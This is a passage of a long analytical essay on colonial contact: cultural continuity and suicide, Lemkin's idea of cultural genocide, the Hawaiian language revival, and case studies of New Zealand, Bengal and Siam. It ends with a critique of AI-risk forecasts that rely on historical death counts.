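Communities with none of the markers had a youth suicide rate of 138, and those with all six had no youth suicides. In a follow-up, *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, Chandler and Lalonde found the same pattern for 1993 to 2000, and almost no correlation between suicide rates and a combined index of poverty, crowding, education and employment.

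Small numbers make some of these results look more striking than they are. Chandler and Lalonde emphasize that 111 of the 196 communities had no youth suicides. But there were only 97 deaths, so at least 99 communities must have had none. If the deaths had been distributed at random among communities of equal size, about 120 would have had none. The highest rate, 3,636 per 100,000, would result from two deaths in five years in a community with eleven young people. The follow-up also reports that more than 90% of the early suicides occurred in less than 10% of the bands, which cannot be right if 85 bands had at least one death each.

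The result for self-government is harder to dismiss. There were about two deaths among 2,201 young people, compared with about twelve expected at the average rate. Chance would seldom produce so large a gap, but this is the largest of six gaps, so it probably overstates the real difference. Chandler and Lalonde also report that largely the same communities had high or low rates in both periods, which is better evidence of a lasting difference than any single rate.

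A lasting difference still does not establish a cause. A community with stable leadership and fewer families in crisis may find it easier both to negotiate self-government and to keep its young people safe. Self-governing communities nearly always had most of the other markers too, so the data cannot separate the markers' effects. Community averages also do not show whether the young people who died were the ones most cut off from their culture. Chandler and Lalonde accept that some unknown third factor may explain the link, and *The RISC research project*, a later study of injuries in the same province, also describes the link as not causal.

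Oster, Grier and colleagues (2014) object in *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* that the markers may reflect local autonomy as much as culture. This seems right, because a band can run its own fire service even if none of its members speak its language. The study that used the markers is therefore better evidence about self-government than about cultural continuity.

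Language is a more direct measure of culture. Oster and colleagues cite a 2007 analysis in which youth suicide was six times lower in British Columbia communities where more than half the members knew their language. In their own study of 31 First Nations in Alberta, diabetes was less common where more people knew the language, even after they adjusted for social and economic differences.

Nunavut, the mainly Inuit territory in northern Canada, does not fit this pattern easily. Most Inuit there still speak Inuktut (the Inuit languages), but suicide is far more common than in the rest of the country. From 2009 to 2013, rates in the four Inuit regions ranged from 60 to 275 per 100,000, compared with 11 in Canada as a whole, according to *Suicide amongst the Inuit of Nunavut*. Loggie compared changes over time in Nunavut's 25 communities and found that suicide tended to fall where more people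 came to use Inuktut as their main language at home. The association was modest, and Loggie tested five measures of language, which made a chance finding more likely. Keeping a language may help, but it did not protect Inuit from the effects of forced relocation and removal to schools.

### Lemkin and cultural genocide

Canada's commission called the residential schools part of a policy of "cultural genocide". The Polish Jewish lawyer Raphael Lemkin included this idea in his original definition of "genocide", a word he coined in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944). He defined genocide as a coordinated attack on the foundations of a group's life, with the aim of destroying the group. The methods included killing its members, but also abolishing its institutions, banning its language, taking its property and persecuting its clergy. Lemkin wrote that the oppressor first destroys the group's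 way of life and then imposes his own.

Lemkin helped prepare the first United Nations draft of a treaty against genocide in 1947. The draft covered physical, biological and cultural genocide, and it counted banning a group's language and destroying its books and monuments as cultural genocide. In October 1948, a General Assembly committee voted 25 to 16 to leave cultural genocide out of the treaty.

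Opponents of the cultural article gave several reasons. The Danish delegate thought it showed a lack of proportion to put mass murder in gas chambers and the closing of libraries in the same treaty. Others argued that cultural rights belonged in agreements on human rights or minorities, or that a vague crime would discourage states from signing. Some governments also had their own policies to protect. Canada, which was still running residential schools, instructed its delegates to oppose the article, and Brazil and New Zealand worried about how it would affect the assimilation of minorities.

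The fear of blurring mass murder with other acts was reasonable, but delegates could have addressed it by defining a separate crime. What states were doing probably influenced the decision as much as the concern for legal clarity did.

The 1948 Genocide Convention kept one part of the proposed article on cultural genocide, a ban on forcibly transferring a group's children to another group if the purpose is to destroy the group. Whether residential schools meet this test is disputed. The children were taken by force, but most went home for holidays or after leaving school, and courts have usually read "destroy" to mean physical or biological destruction. Canada's House of Commons nevertheless passed a motion in 2022 that called the schools genocide.

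### Change by choice, and the revival of Hawaiian

The main objection to treating cultural loss as a harm is that cultures also change because people want them to. Peoples of the Great Plains built a new way of life around horses that Europeans had brought. Parents may raise children in a national language because it leads to better jobs, and outsiders have no right to make them keep a traditional way of life. Lemkin accepted much of this and distinguished gradual borrowing between cultures from deliberate destruction.

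People's choices depend on the options they have. A mother who speaks English to her son because his teacher will beat him for speaking Inuktitut has not made a free choice. Learning a national language also doesn't require giving up another. Bromham and colleagues cite research in which children taught partly in their first language usually did better at school overall and became just as proficient in the national language. Where people could have kept both languages but lost one, the usefulness of the new language doesn't explain the loss.

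Hawaiian went through both kinds of change. American missionaries arrived in 1820 and helped create a written form of the language, and Hawaiians eagerly took up reading. Publishers later produced about a hundred newspapers in Hawaiian. From the 1850s the kingdom's government also supported schools that taught in English, and many parents preferred them. By 1895 fewer than 1% of pupils attended schools that taught in Hawaiian. A law of 1896, three years after the overthrow of the monarchy, made English the required language of teaching, and teachers punished children for speaking Hawaiian. The law completed a shift that was already far advanced, but it also removed the option of returning to schooling in Hawaiian.

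By the early 1980s, fewer than fifty children outside the privately owned island of Niʻihau spoke Hawaiian fluently. The state had made Hawaiian an official language in 1978 but still restricted teaching in it. In 1983 educators founded ʻAha Pūnana Leo, which opened preschools where staff spoke only Hawaiian, a model they borrowed from the Māori. Parents lobbied the legislature, which lifted the restriction in 1986, and public schools began immersion classes the next year. The first students taught in Hawaiian throughout their schooling graduated in 1999. Surveys from 2009 to 2013 found that about 18,600 people in the state spoke Hawaiian at home.

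The recovery is real but partial. Some children are again growing up with Hawaiian as a first language, but Hawaiian speakers were little more than 1% of the state's residents, and many had learned the language as adults or at school. Some older native speakers notice differences between their own Hawaiian and the Hawaiian taught in classrooms. The revival did not restore the Hawaiians' kingdom or return its lands to them.

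Hawaiian also had advantages that most endangered languages lack: elderly speakers who could still teach, a community on Niʻihau that had never stopped using it, public money, and more than 100,000 pages of old newspapers. Bromham and colleagues expect 1,500 or more languages to fall out of use this century, and about a third of these have little or no documentation. If the last speakers die before anyone records their languages, their descendants will have almost nothing to learn from.

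## Case histories: New Zealand, Bengal and Siam

Histories of particular places can show which loss came first, what the leaders thought they were agreeing to, and when they could still have refused. Counts of states, people, acres and speakers show how much a people had lost by a certain date, but seldom show these things. New Zealand, Bengal and Siam (now Thailand) all faced Britain during its expansion, with very different results. Māori lost most of their land and became a minority, most of Bengal's farmers stayed on their fields under a foreign government, and Siam never became a colony.

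These three cases cannot establish how often each outcome occurred. They were chosen from several hundred because they ended differently and left good records. All three peoples survived, but a people that died out in its first epidemic would have left no treaties to compare. Even if the three had been picked at random, their survival would be weak evidence that most peoples survived contact, because all three would be survivors one time in eight if only half of all peoples had survived.

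### New Zealand declares independence

By the early 1830s, European traders, whalers and settlers were arriving in New Zealand in growing numbers, and no authority could restrain the lawless ones. Keane, in *He Whakaputanga*, describes how thirteen northern chiefs wrote to King William IV in 1831 to ask for his protection. Britain sent an official Resident, James Busby, without soldiers or police. When a Frenchman named Charles de Thierry seemed to be on his way to found his own state at Hokianga, in the far north, Busby called the northern chiefs together. Thirty-four of them signed a declaration of independence on 28 October 1835, and later signatures brought the total to 52 by 1839.

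The declaration announced an independent state, the United Tribes of New Zealand. The chiefs claimed all sovereign power collectively and promised to meet every autumn to make laws. They also asked the king to be a parent to the young state, "lest our authority and leadership be ended", in the translation published by NZHistory.

Britain recognised the new state in 1836, but the promised congress never met, partly because some tribes were at war with each other. Historians disagree about whether the declaration was mainly Busby's attempt to get help in keeping order or the chiefs' own bid for recognition abroad. Either way, it led Britain to acknowledge that the country was independent, which was one of the reasons Britain thought it needed a treaty before taking over.

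### A treaty with two texts

The matter became urgent when a private firm, the New Zealand Company, prepared to send out settlers on its own. The Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that investigates Māori claims against the government, recounts what followed in *Signing of te Tiriti*. The British government sent Captain William Hobson to obtain Māori consent, and on 6 February 1840 he and at least 43 chiefs signed a treaty at Waitangi. By the end of the year, over 500 Māori had signed. All but 39 of them signed a Māori text rather than an English one, and the two differ on the points that mattered most.

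| Article | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chiefs cede sovereignty | The chiefs give *kāwanatanga*, or governorship |
| 2 | The Queen guarantees possession of lands, forests and fisheries, and only the Crown may buy land | The Queen upholds *rangatiratanga*, or chiefly authority, over lands and treasured things, and the chiefs agree to sell land to her at agreed prices |
| 3 | Māori receive royal protection and citizenship | Māori receive the same rights and duties as the people of England |

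*Kāwanatanga* comes from *kawana*, the Māori form of "governor". Māori knew the word from the New Testament, where Pontius Pilate is a governor, and from the governor of New South Wales. The 1835 declaration had used two stronger words for sovereign power, *kīngitanga* and *mana*. Keane points out that neither appears in the treaty's first article. *Rangatiratanga*, which the treaty promised to uphold, was the declaration's word for independence. A chief who knew both Māori documents could reasonably conclude that he was keeping his independence and letting a governor deal with the British. According to Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki*, the people who explained the treaty stressed its benefits and played down how completely authority would pass to the Crown.

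The chiefs had some idea of the risk. In the debate at Waitangi, several objected that a governor would stand above them, and some demanded that he go home. The Tribunal concluded in 2014 that the northern chiefs who signed did not cede sovereignty but agreed to share power with a governor. That seems the best reading of what they meant. In 1840 the difference had little practical effect, because the governor had hardly any soldiers and could not have enforced the English version.

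### Settler majority and war

In 1840 there was one settler for every 40 Māori. Pool and Kukutai write in *Taupori Māori* that the two groups were equal in number by 1860, and that soon after 1874 Māori were less than a tenth of the population. Māori had helped the colony through its early years. Coleman, Dixon and Maré's (2005) statistical history of the Māori economy describes how Māori communities adopted new crops, flour mills and large ships, supplied the immigrants with food and timber, and exported to Australia.

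Most of the land changed hands before the main wars. The treaty's second article gave the Crown a monopoly on buying Māori land, which it used to buy two-thirds of the country, according to Tupu.nz's *Mā te whenua e whanake ai te whānau*. This included most of the South Island, where few Māori lived. In a single purchase in 1848, officials bought more than 13 million acres for £2,000, about a penny for every 28 acres, and set aside roughly 6,400 acres as reserves for the sellers.

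In the North Island, Māori resisted further land sales. In 1858 several tribes chose a king, the Waikato chief Te Wherowhero, to unite them and keep their land. He had signed the declaration of independence but not the treaty. Fighting began in Taranaki in 1860, after the Crown bought a block at Waitara from one chief over the objections of a more senior one. In July 1863, British troops invaded the Waikato, the centre of the king's support.

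Māori fought well. At Gate Pā in April 1864, about 230 defenders in trenches and bunkers repelled an assault by a force of 1,700. But the Crown could keep well over 10,000 soldiers in service, whereas Māori fighters also had to plant and harvest, and seldom gathered in groups of more than 2,000. Some tribes fought for the Crown. By mid-1864, the king and his followers had retreated south and settlers were moving into the Waikato.

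The New Zealand Settlements Act of December 1863 let the governor take land in any district where a tribe, or a considerable number of its members, had been in rebellion. He could also take land from neighbours who had stayed out of the war, and they could apply for compensation. The government confiscated 3.2 million acres. Coleman and colleagues report that it later returned a quarter of the land and paid for another quarter.

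Confiscation ruined some tribes but accounts for a small part of the land Māori lost nationally. Between 1860 and 1891, Māori holdings fell by 10.3 million acres. Less than a quarter of that was confiscated land that the government did not return, and most of the rest went through a court.

### The Native Land Court

Under Māori custom, land belonged to a *hapū*, a group of related families. Members could use it by right of descent as long as they contributed to the group, but none could sell any of it to an outsider on their own authority. The Waitangi Tribunal's *He Kura Whenua ka Rokohanga* (2016) traces how Parliament, which had no Māori members at the time, replaced this system. Acts of 1862 and 1865 ended the Crown's monopoly on buying and set up a Native Land Court to turn customary rights into titles that the owners could sell.

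At first, the court put no more than ten names on each title. Communities named their chiefs, expecting them to act as trustees, but legally they were absolute owners. Many sold, often to pay debts they had taken on for the tribe, and everyone else lost their land. An amendment in 1867 allowed the court to record the other owners and block sales. The chief judge, Francis Fenton, had drafted the 1865 Act and thought its whole purpose was to end communal ownership, so he was reluctant to use the new provision.

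An Act of 1873 required the court to list every owner, which made sales easier. Each owner now held an undivided interest, meaning a share of the whole block rather than a particular piece of it. Suppose 200 people own 10,000 acres in equal shares. None of them can fence off their 50 acres or borrow against them, and the group has no legal way to make decisions together. A buyer approaches people one at a time, offering cash to those in debt, until he has 80 shares. He then asks the court to divide the block and receives 4,000 acres. The other 120 owners never agreed, and they have to pay to attend the hearing or risk being left out of the new title. At first a division required a majority of the owners, but from 1882 any one of them could ask for it.

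Inheritance made the shares even less useful, because the court divided each one equally among the owner's children. The same thing later happened to allotted land in the United States. One judge compared the whole process to cutting the band around a bundle of sticks so that someone could break them one by one.

Parliament kept adding safeguards for Māori land, but each depended on a government that also wanted land for settlers. District officers were supposed to reserve 50 acres for every Māori man, woman and child, but had hardly begun when Parliament abolished the scheme in 1886. Commissioners who checked private purchases for fraud routinely approved very low prices, and had no power over purchases by the Crown, the largest buyer. The court banned the sale of more than 1.2 million acres between 1870 and 1886. In the 1890s, a third of the owners could have such a ban lifted, and an Act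 of 1909 cancelled all the bans.

Historians disagree about whether Parliament designed individual titles to transfer land or mainly to give buyers and lenders security. Māori cooperated at first because they wanted to develop their land and trade. But by 1873 it was plain that Māori were losing land through these titles, and official inquiries described this again in 1891 and 1907. Parliament's original motive matters less than its decision to continue, since it did not change the basic form of title until the 1950s.

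Māori leaders proposed alternatives throughout, usually tribal committees with legal power over land. In the 1890s they formed their own parliament, Kotahitanga, which won a halt to government purchases in 1899. Purchases resumed in 1905, after it had disbanded.

### Decline and recovery

The land and population figures below come from Coleman and colleagues. Until 1976 the census figures cover people with half or more Māori descent, and the last figure covers people who identified as Māori.

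| Year | Māori land (million acres) | Share of the country | Māori population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 66.4 | 100% | about 80,000 |
| 1860 | 21.4 | 32% | 56,000 (1858) |
| 1891 | 11.1 | 17% | 44,000 |
| 1911 | 7.1 | 11% | 53,000 |
| 1939 | 4.0 | 6% | 82,000 (1936) |
| 1975 | 3.0 | 5% | 270,000 (1976) |
| 1996 | 3.7 | 6% | 523,000 |

By 1939 Māori had about 49 acres per person, just under the 50 acres that officials in 1873 had treated as the minimum a person needed.

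The Māori population fell to a low of about 42,000 in 1896. The size of the loss depends on the starting estimate. Pool and Kukutai favour 100,000 for 1769, which implies a loss of 58%. An article in the NZ Herald objects that this figure was little more than a guess by a naturalist who had seen mainly the thinly populated south. It cites later visitors whose estimates for the 1820s ranged from 130,000 to over 500,000. The highest would imply a loss of more than 90%, but it is hard to reconcile with the evidence that Māori had settled the country only about five centuries earlier.

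New diseases caused most of the decline in the Māori population, and losing land made it worse. Pool and Kukutai report that wherever Māori lost land, more of their children died, and that the increase took several decades to reverse. Forty percent of Māori girls born in the 1890s died before their first birthday. Many colonists expected Māori to die out, and in 1856 one politician said it was Europeans' duty to "smooth down" their dying pillow. James Carroll, a Māori cabinet minister, predicted in 1891 that the decline would stop, and it did within a decade. Immunity was growing, and Māori doctors such as Māui Pōmare and Peter Buck led health campaigns in the villages. By the 1950s the Māori population was growing by more than 4% a year.

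Māori did not regain their land as their population recovered. Their numbers rose by a quarter between 1896 and 1911, while land sales continued. Later generations moved to the towns for work, and the share of Māori living in urban areas rose from 26% in 1945 to 71% in 1971.

### Redress and the dispute in 2026

Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 and in 1985 let it hear claims going back to 1840. Since the 1990s, governments have settled many of these claims with apologies, money and some land. The settlements are worth only a small part of what was lost. Waikato tribes received NZ$170 million in 1995 for confiscated land that they valued at about $12 billion.

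Parliament was still passing settlement laws in 2026. Tukaki (2026), in *180 Years On*, reports that in August it passed the Nelson Tenths Bill, which concerns land that the New Zealand Company had promised to reserve for Māori in the 1840s. In *Generations of Waiting End as Waikaremoana Hapū Settlement Passes Parliament* (2026), Tukaki reports that Parliament then passed a settlement law for the *hapū* of Waikaremoana.

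At the same time, the government was reducing the treaty's role in law, arguing that its reforms would treat all New Zealanders equally. According to The Straits Times' *New Maori generation seeks to reshape New Zealand's political landscape* (2026), some 42,000 people protested at Parliament in 2024 against a bill to redefine the treaty's principles, and the bill later failed. In July 2026, the Tribunal urged the government to pause its changes to treaty clauses in other laws, according to Tukaki's *Waitangi Tribunal Calls for Immediate Halt to Treaty Clause Reforms* (2026). By September, three more bills of this kind were before Parliament, according to Tukaki's *MAD END-OF-TERM TIRITI DASH* (2026).

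The parties' positions in the 2026 election ranged from entrenching the treaty to curbing its role, according to Rātana's *Where political parties stand on Te Tiriti o Waitangi* (2026). The governing coalition finished one seat short of a majority, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026), and needed the support of a small centrist party to stay in power. Māori are about 17.5% of the population and have seven dedicated seats. They have real influence over what the treaty means in law, but the decision is made by a parliament elected mostly by non-Māori.

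### Bengal: from trader to tax collector

The newcomer in Bengal was the East India Company, chartered in London in 1600, which bought cotton and silk cloth there and paid mostly in silver. It traded with the permission of the Mughal emperor and his governor, the nawab, who by the eighteenth century ruled almost independently. In 1717 an emperor exempted the Company from customs duties in return for 3,000 rupees a year. Its employees abused the exemption by using it for their private trade.

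In 1756 a new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, objected to this and to the Company's fortifications, and captured its base at Calcutta. The Company sent Robert Clive from Madras with an army. Clive retook the city and then joined a plot already forming at the nawab's court. Bankers who feared for their fortunes wanted a different ruler, and so did Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders. At Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, two-thirds of them Indian, against the nawab's roughly 50,000. Much of the nawab's army stood aside, as Mir Jafar had arranged, and the Company lost only a few dozen men.

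Mir Jafar became nawab and owed his allies more than £2 million. When he fell behind with the payments, the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who handed over the revenue of three districts. Mir Qasim moved his capital away from Calcutta and trained a modern army. The British were not paying internal customs duties, so he abolished the duties for everyone to let Indian merchants compete. Company officials treated this as an attack on their rights, and the dispute led to war. The Company defeated Mir Qasim and his allies, the Mughal emperor and the ruler of neighbouring Awadh, at Buxar in October 1764.

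The following year, the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in exchange for 2.6 million rupees a year. Formally, the Company became a tax official of the Mughal Empire. The nawab kept his title and responsibility for criminal justice but depended on an allowance from the Company.

Before this grant, the Company had shipped silver from Europe to pay for cloth. Afterward, it could use taxes, including the weavers' own, to buy cloth and pay soldiers. Its armies in India grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to more than 150,000 in 1805, most of them Indian. Each conquest brought in more revenue, which paid for more troops.

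Very few Britons took part. The economic historian Angus Maddison put the number of Britons in all of India in 1805 at about 31,000, of whom 22,000 were in the army and 2,000 in civil government. India had perhaps 200 million people, or roughly 6,500 for every Briton. Indian clerks kept the accounts, Indian bankers advanced the money, and Indian landholders collected the rent on which the tax depended.

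### Subsidiary alliances

Outside Bengal, the Company often preferred controlling a ruler to replacing him. Its main tool was the subsidiary alliance, which Governor-General Richard Wellesley used widely from 1798. A ruler who signed one agreed to:

- accept a force of Company troops, under British officers, in his territory
- pay for it, in cash or by giving up land
- dismiss any French or other European officers he employed
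- deal with other states only through the Company
- receive a British resident at his court.

In return, the Company promised to defend him, which was valuable to a prince with hostile neighbours or ambitious relatives. The nizam of Hyderabad signed in 1798 partly because he feared the Marathas, a powerful confederacy to his west.

The payments tended to grow until the ruler could not meet them. In Awadh, on the Ganges, the ruler began paying for Company troops after his defeat at Buxar. The Company raised its price several times, and by 1798 the annual charge was 7.6 million rupees. In 1801 Wellesley pressed the ruler to disband most of his own army and give up about half his territory to pay for more British troops. The remaining half had to support the same court. The Company's army protected Awadh's rulers from their subjects, so they had less reason to govern well, and in 1856 the Company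 annexed what was left, citing misgovernment.

A prince who resisted therefore faced an army that he was paying for. He could have refused the first treaty, but at that point the threat was usually a neighbour, and the Company seemed to offer protection.

### The famine of 1770

The rains failed in Bengal and Bihar in 1768 and 1769, four years after the East India Company took over the revenue. By 1770 people were selling their tools and eating leaves, and smallpox spread among those who had left home to look for food. The Company waived little of the tax and spent little on relief. Some of its employees and their agents traded in grain while prices rose.

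The usual estimate of the death toll is 10 million, a third of the population. It goes back to Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772 and reported that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. He based this estimate on reports and a tour of part of the country, and Bengal had no census for another century. The historian Rajat Datta argued from district records that the famine was severe mainly in the west and north, while much of the eastern delta escaped, and put the deaths at around 1.2 million. If about 30 million people lived in the provinces, 33% of them died by the first estimate and 4% by Datta's.

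Datta makes a strong case that the famine was uneven, so a third is probably too high as an average death rate. His estimate of total deaths is less certain, because the surviving records cover tax collection much better than burials.

The revenue is better documented. Hastings wrote that the Company collected more in 1771 than in 1768 because the revenue had been "violently kept up to its former standard". Officials made the survivors of a village pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled. Earlier Indian rulers had also taxed people during famines, and the drought would have killed many under any government. But a nawab who ruined his tax base had to rule with less revenue afterwards, whereas a Company official could hope to return to England with his savings in a few years.

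Most Bengalis survived, on either estimate, and no large body of settlers came to replace them.

### Siam and the Bowring Treaty

King Mongkut of Siam came to the throne in 1851. He knew that Britain had defeated China in the 1840s, and he saw it take the south of neighbouring Burma in 1852. In 1855 Sir John Bowring, the governor of Hong Kong, came to Bangkok to ask for a trade treaty, and Mongkut agreed within weeks. The treaty had four main effects:

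- Siam could charge no more than 3% duty on imports.
- British merchants could buy directly from producers, which ended the royal monopolies on foreign trade.
- British subjects in Siam answered to a British consul and not to Siamese courts.
- Neither side could change the terms without the other's consent, and the treaty had no end date.

Other Western governments soon obtained similar treaties. Consular protection also spread to non-Europeans. People from British Burma or French Indochina could register as foreign subjects, and some Chinese merchants in Bangkok did the same to escape Siamese courts. Mongkut made up some of the lost revenue by taxing opium, gambling and alcohol. Rice exports grew more than tenfold by the First World War, so the treaty gave Britain much of what it might have wanted from a colony without paying to run one.

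France wanted territory, and in 1863 it made Cambodia, which had paid tribute to Siam, a protectorate. In July 1893, two French gunboats forced their way past the forts at the mouth of the Chao Phraya River and anchored at Bangkok. Siam had hoped for British help, but Britain advised it to accept France's terms. Siam gave up its claim to the land east of the Mekong, which is most of what is now Laos, and paid an indemnity. It ceded more land to France in treaties of 1904 and 1907, and in 1909 it gave Britain four Malay states in return for a railway loan and some concessions on legal jurisdiction.

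Thai nationalists have often put these losses at nearly half the kingdom. In *Siam Mapped* (1994), the historian Thongchai Winichakul objected that much of this land had never been Siamese in the modern sense. Small rulers along the Mekong paid tribute to two or three overlords at once, and Siam and France were competing to turn such ties into exclusive control. On this view, Siam lost some territory of its own, but it also failed to annex land that belonged to other peoples.

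Mongkut's son Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, replaced hereditary governors with salaried officials, built railways, phased out slavery and introduced conscription. He hired foreign advisers, mixing nationalities so that no single power dominated, and avoided foreign loans until 1905. Siam kept its independence, but the reforms ended the self-government of several neighbouring states that Bangkok had controlled only loosely. Chiang Mai's princes lost their powers step by step, and in 1902 Siamese officials arrested the raja of Patani, a Malay state in the south, when he resisted.

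### Why Siam survived

Many accounts attribute Siam's independence to the two kings' diplomacy and reforms. These probably helped, but Burma's history gives reason to doubt that they were decisive. King Mindon, who ruled what remained of Burma from 1853 to 1878, also reorganised taxes, built factories and a telegraph, and sent missions to Europe. Britain annexed the rest of the kingdom in 1885, after his successor quarrelled with a British timber company and sought closer ties with France.

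The main difference between Siam and Burma was probably location. Burma bordered British India, and no other European colony stood in the way of its annexation, whereas Siam lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 Britain and France agreed, without consulting Siam, that neither would send troops into the Chao Phraya basin, the centre of the kingdom, without the other's consent. The agreement did not cover Siam's outer regions, where it went on losing land. Across countries, old states with long histories of farming escaped colonisation more often, but Burma fits that description as well as Siam does, so the pattern does not explain why their outcomes differed.

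Siam gave up part of its self-government to keep its independence. For about seventy years it could not set its own tariffs, so it could neither shelter new industries nor raise much revenue from trade. It also could not try many of the foreigners living in its capital. In a secret agreement of 1897, it promised not to grant territory or special privileges in the Malay Peninsula to any third country without Britain's approval. Under a strict test of control over foreign relations, this might count as a partial loss of independence. Still, the king appointed his own ministers, commanded his own army and chose which reforms to make first, none of which an Indian prince under a subsidiary alliance could do freely.

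### Speed, consent and labour compared

| | New Zealand | Bengal | Siam |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the newcomers mainly wanted | Land | Taxes and cloth | Trade, then border territory |
| First decisive agreement or battle | 1840 | 1757 | 1855 |
| Years until newcomers controlled the main source of power | About 25 | 8 | Never |
| Newcomers' share of the population | Over 90% by the 1880s | Well under 0.1% | Well under 0.1% |
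| End of foreign control | Has not ended | 1947 | 1937 |

Bengal lost control fastest, because the Company could take over a tax system that already worked. In New Zealand the Crown had to wait for immigrants to arrive. Siam had nearly forty years between the Bowring Treaty and the gunboats, which gave it time to build an administration.

In all three places, someone with local authority signed an agreement with the newcomers. Mongkut understood his treaty best, although he signed it knowing what had happened to China. The chiefs at Waitangi consented to something, but probably not to what the Crown later claimed. The Mughal emperor had lost a battle ten months before he granted the *diwani*, and the people who would pay the taxes had no part in the decision. A signature is therefore poor evidence of consent unless we also know what the signer could have refused.

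The newcomers also had local allies everywhere. People in these societies did not necessarily think of themselves as one side, which weakens the claim that unity would have saved them. Māori tribes had recently been fighting one another with muskets, and a tribe that joined the Crown might be settling an older and more pressing quarrel. Mir Jafar wanted to be nawab and could not have known that the Company would govern Bengal within a decade. Each choice made sense against a known enemy, and the harm appeared only once the ally had become stronger than that enemy.

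Needing local labour stopped newcomers from driving people off the land, but it did not make them treat people well. The East India Company could not have governed Bengal without local farmers, weavers and soldiers, yet it still collected the full tax during a famine. In New Zealand, settlers depended on Māori food and transport in the 1840s, which gave Māori bargaining power. Māori lost that power once there were enough settlers to farm for themselves, and within a few years the government was confiscating Māori land.

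It is harder to date the point after which a people could no longer reverse its losses without some change from outside. In New Zealand it probably came between 1860 and 1864, when settlers drew level with Māori in numbers and the Crown conquered the Waikato. Māori could perhaps have won a war in 1845, but they no longer could by 1870, when Britain withdrew its last regiment and the settlers kept control without it.

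After the Battle of Buxar in 1764, no nawab of Bengal had the money to raise an army. But the East India Company depended on Indian soldiers, and in 1857 most of its Bengal army mutinied. Joined by many civilians, the mutineers took Delhi and much of the Ganges plain. Britain regained the region with reinforcements from overseas and with Sikh, Punjabi and Gurkha troops. In 1947, a mass independence movement succeeded against a Britain that the Second World War had left nearly bankrupt.

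Siam never reached that point, but it could not end its treaties alone. It joined the Allies in 1917 and used its place at the peace conference to ask for new terms. The United States agreed in 1920, on condition that the other powers also gave up their tariff privileges. Britain and France followed in the mid-1920s, and new treaties in 1937 ended the last foreign rights over Siamese courts.

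## What death counts and AI forecasts measure

The East India Company lost only a few dozen men at Plassey, the battle that led to its rule of Bengal. People who compile lists of the worst events in history rank events by how many died, so a battle that small would never be included. Yet forecasters use these lists to judge how badly advanced AI could go.

### The argument from past death fractions

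The reasoning of those who infer from such lists that AI is unlikely to kill everyone runs roughly as follows:

1. Historians have estimated the death tolls of the worst wars, famines, epidemics and conquests.
2. None of these killed more than a limited share of humanity, at most about 14% on the estimates given earlier.
3. The deadlier the event, the less often anything like it has happened.
4. An event that killed everyone would be at least seven times as deadly as any on record.
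5. Without strong evidence that a new danger is unlike the old ones, the chance that it kills everyone is therefore very small.

The argument is reasonable, but the record doesn't show how small the chance is. Eleven events since 1500 each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. If events ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, extending that pattern to an event that kills everyone gives a chance of about 2% per century. If they are thirty times as rare, the chance is about 0.2%. There have been too few very large disasters to tell which pattern is right.

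Both figures are probably too high for ordinary disasters, since the last survivors are the hardest to kill. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people are widely scattered and live in different circumstances, so anyone who argues that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why rescue, adaptation and plain survival would all fail. But nobody could have recorded an event that killed everyone, so the absence of one from the record is weaker evidence against extinction than it seems.

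The choice of comparison matters even more. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a 2023 project that brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. That comparison makes extinction look much more likely, but those animals, unlike people, could not negotiate, surrender or work for the newcomers.

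All five steps are about deaths. To conclude that AI is unlikely to do lasting harm of any kind, a forecaster must also assume that the worst lasting harms kill a large share of the people they affect. The history of contact contradicts that assumption.

A record of deaths gives the date, place and number of dead for each event, and perhaps the population. Historians can add forgotten massacres and correct old censuses, but the record will still not show who governed the survivors. Even a perfect record would show nothing unusual in the years when Britain took over the foreign relations of Jaisalmer and Tonga.

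### Hawaii in 1893

Hancock, in *On the Overthrow of the Hawaiian Monarchy, 1893*, dates the Hawaiian kingdom from about 1795, when Kamehameha I conquered Oʻahu. Britain and France recognised its independence in 1843. Hancock objects to treating the overthrow as a single event, and the events of 1887 support that objection. The Honolulu Rifles, a militia of white residents, forced King Kalākaua that year to sign a constitution that moved most of his power to his cabinet. The constitution also gave the vote to American and European residents, while a property requirement kept many Hawaiians from voting for the upper house.

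In January 1893 Kalākaua's sister and successor, Queen Liliʻuokalani, tried to replace this constitution. She backed down when her ministers would not support her, but thirteen businessmen and lawyers had already begun planning to remove her. According to NVLC, a veterans' history centre in Honolulu, six of them were citizens of the kingdom and seven were foreign residents, and they wanted the United States to annex the islands.

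The American minister in Honolulu, John L. Stevens, was part of the plot and had a warship land troops. According to Greenspan at History.com, more than 120 marines and sailors marched past the palace on 16 January with a Gatling gun and camped a few hundred yards away. The next day the plotters proclaimed a provisional government, and Stevens recognised it.

The queen gave up her authority under protest, saying she wanted to avoid loss of life. She asked the American government to "undo the action of its representative". President Grover Cleveland sent an investigator and then asked the new rulers to restore her, but they refused. The United States annexed Hawaii in 1898, although more than 21,000 people had signed petitions against it.

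On the day Hawaii lost its monarchy, the *Daily Bulletin* reported that John Good had shot a policeman named Leialoha in the chest. *It Wasn't 'Bloodless'* (Young, 2026) uses this report to correct the common description of the overthrow as bloodless. Leialoha survived, so that day adds nothing to a count of deaths.

Few people were hurt because the contest was so one-sided. If the queen had ordered her guards to fight, dozens or hundreds of people might have died, and she would probably have lost anyway. The overthrow would then rank as a worse event by number of deaths, although Hawaiians would have lost no more of their independence. A very large gap in power can lower the death toll because the weaker side sees that fighting is pointless.

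### Losses in Hawaii, Bengal and New Zealand

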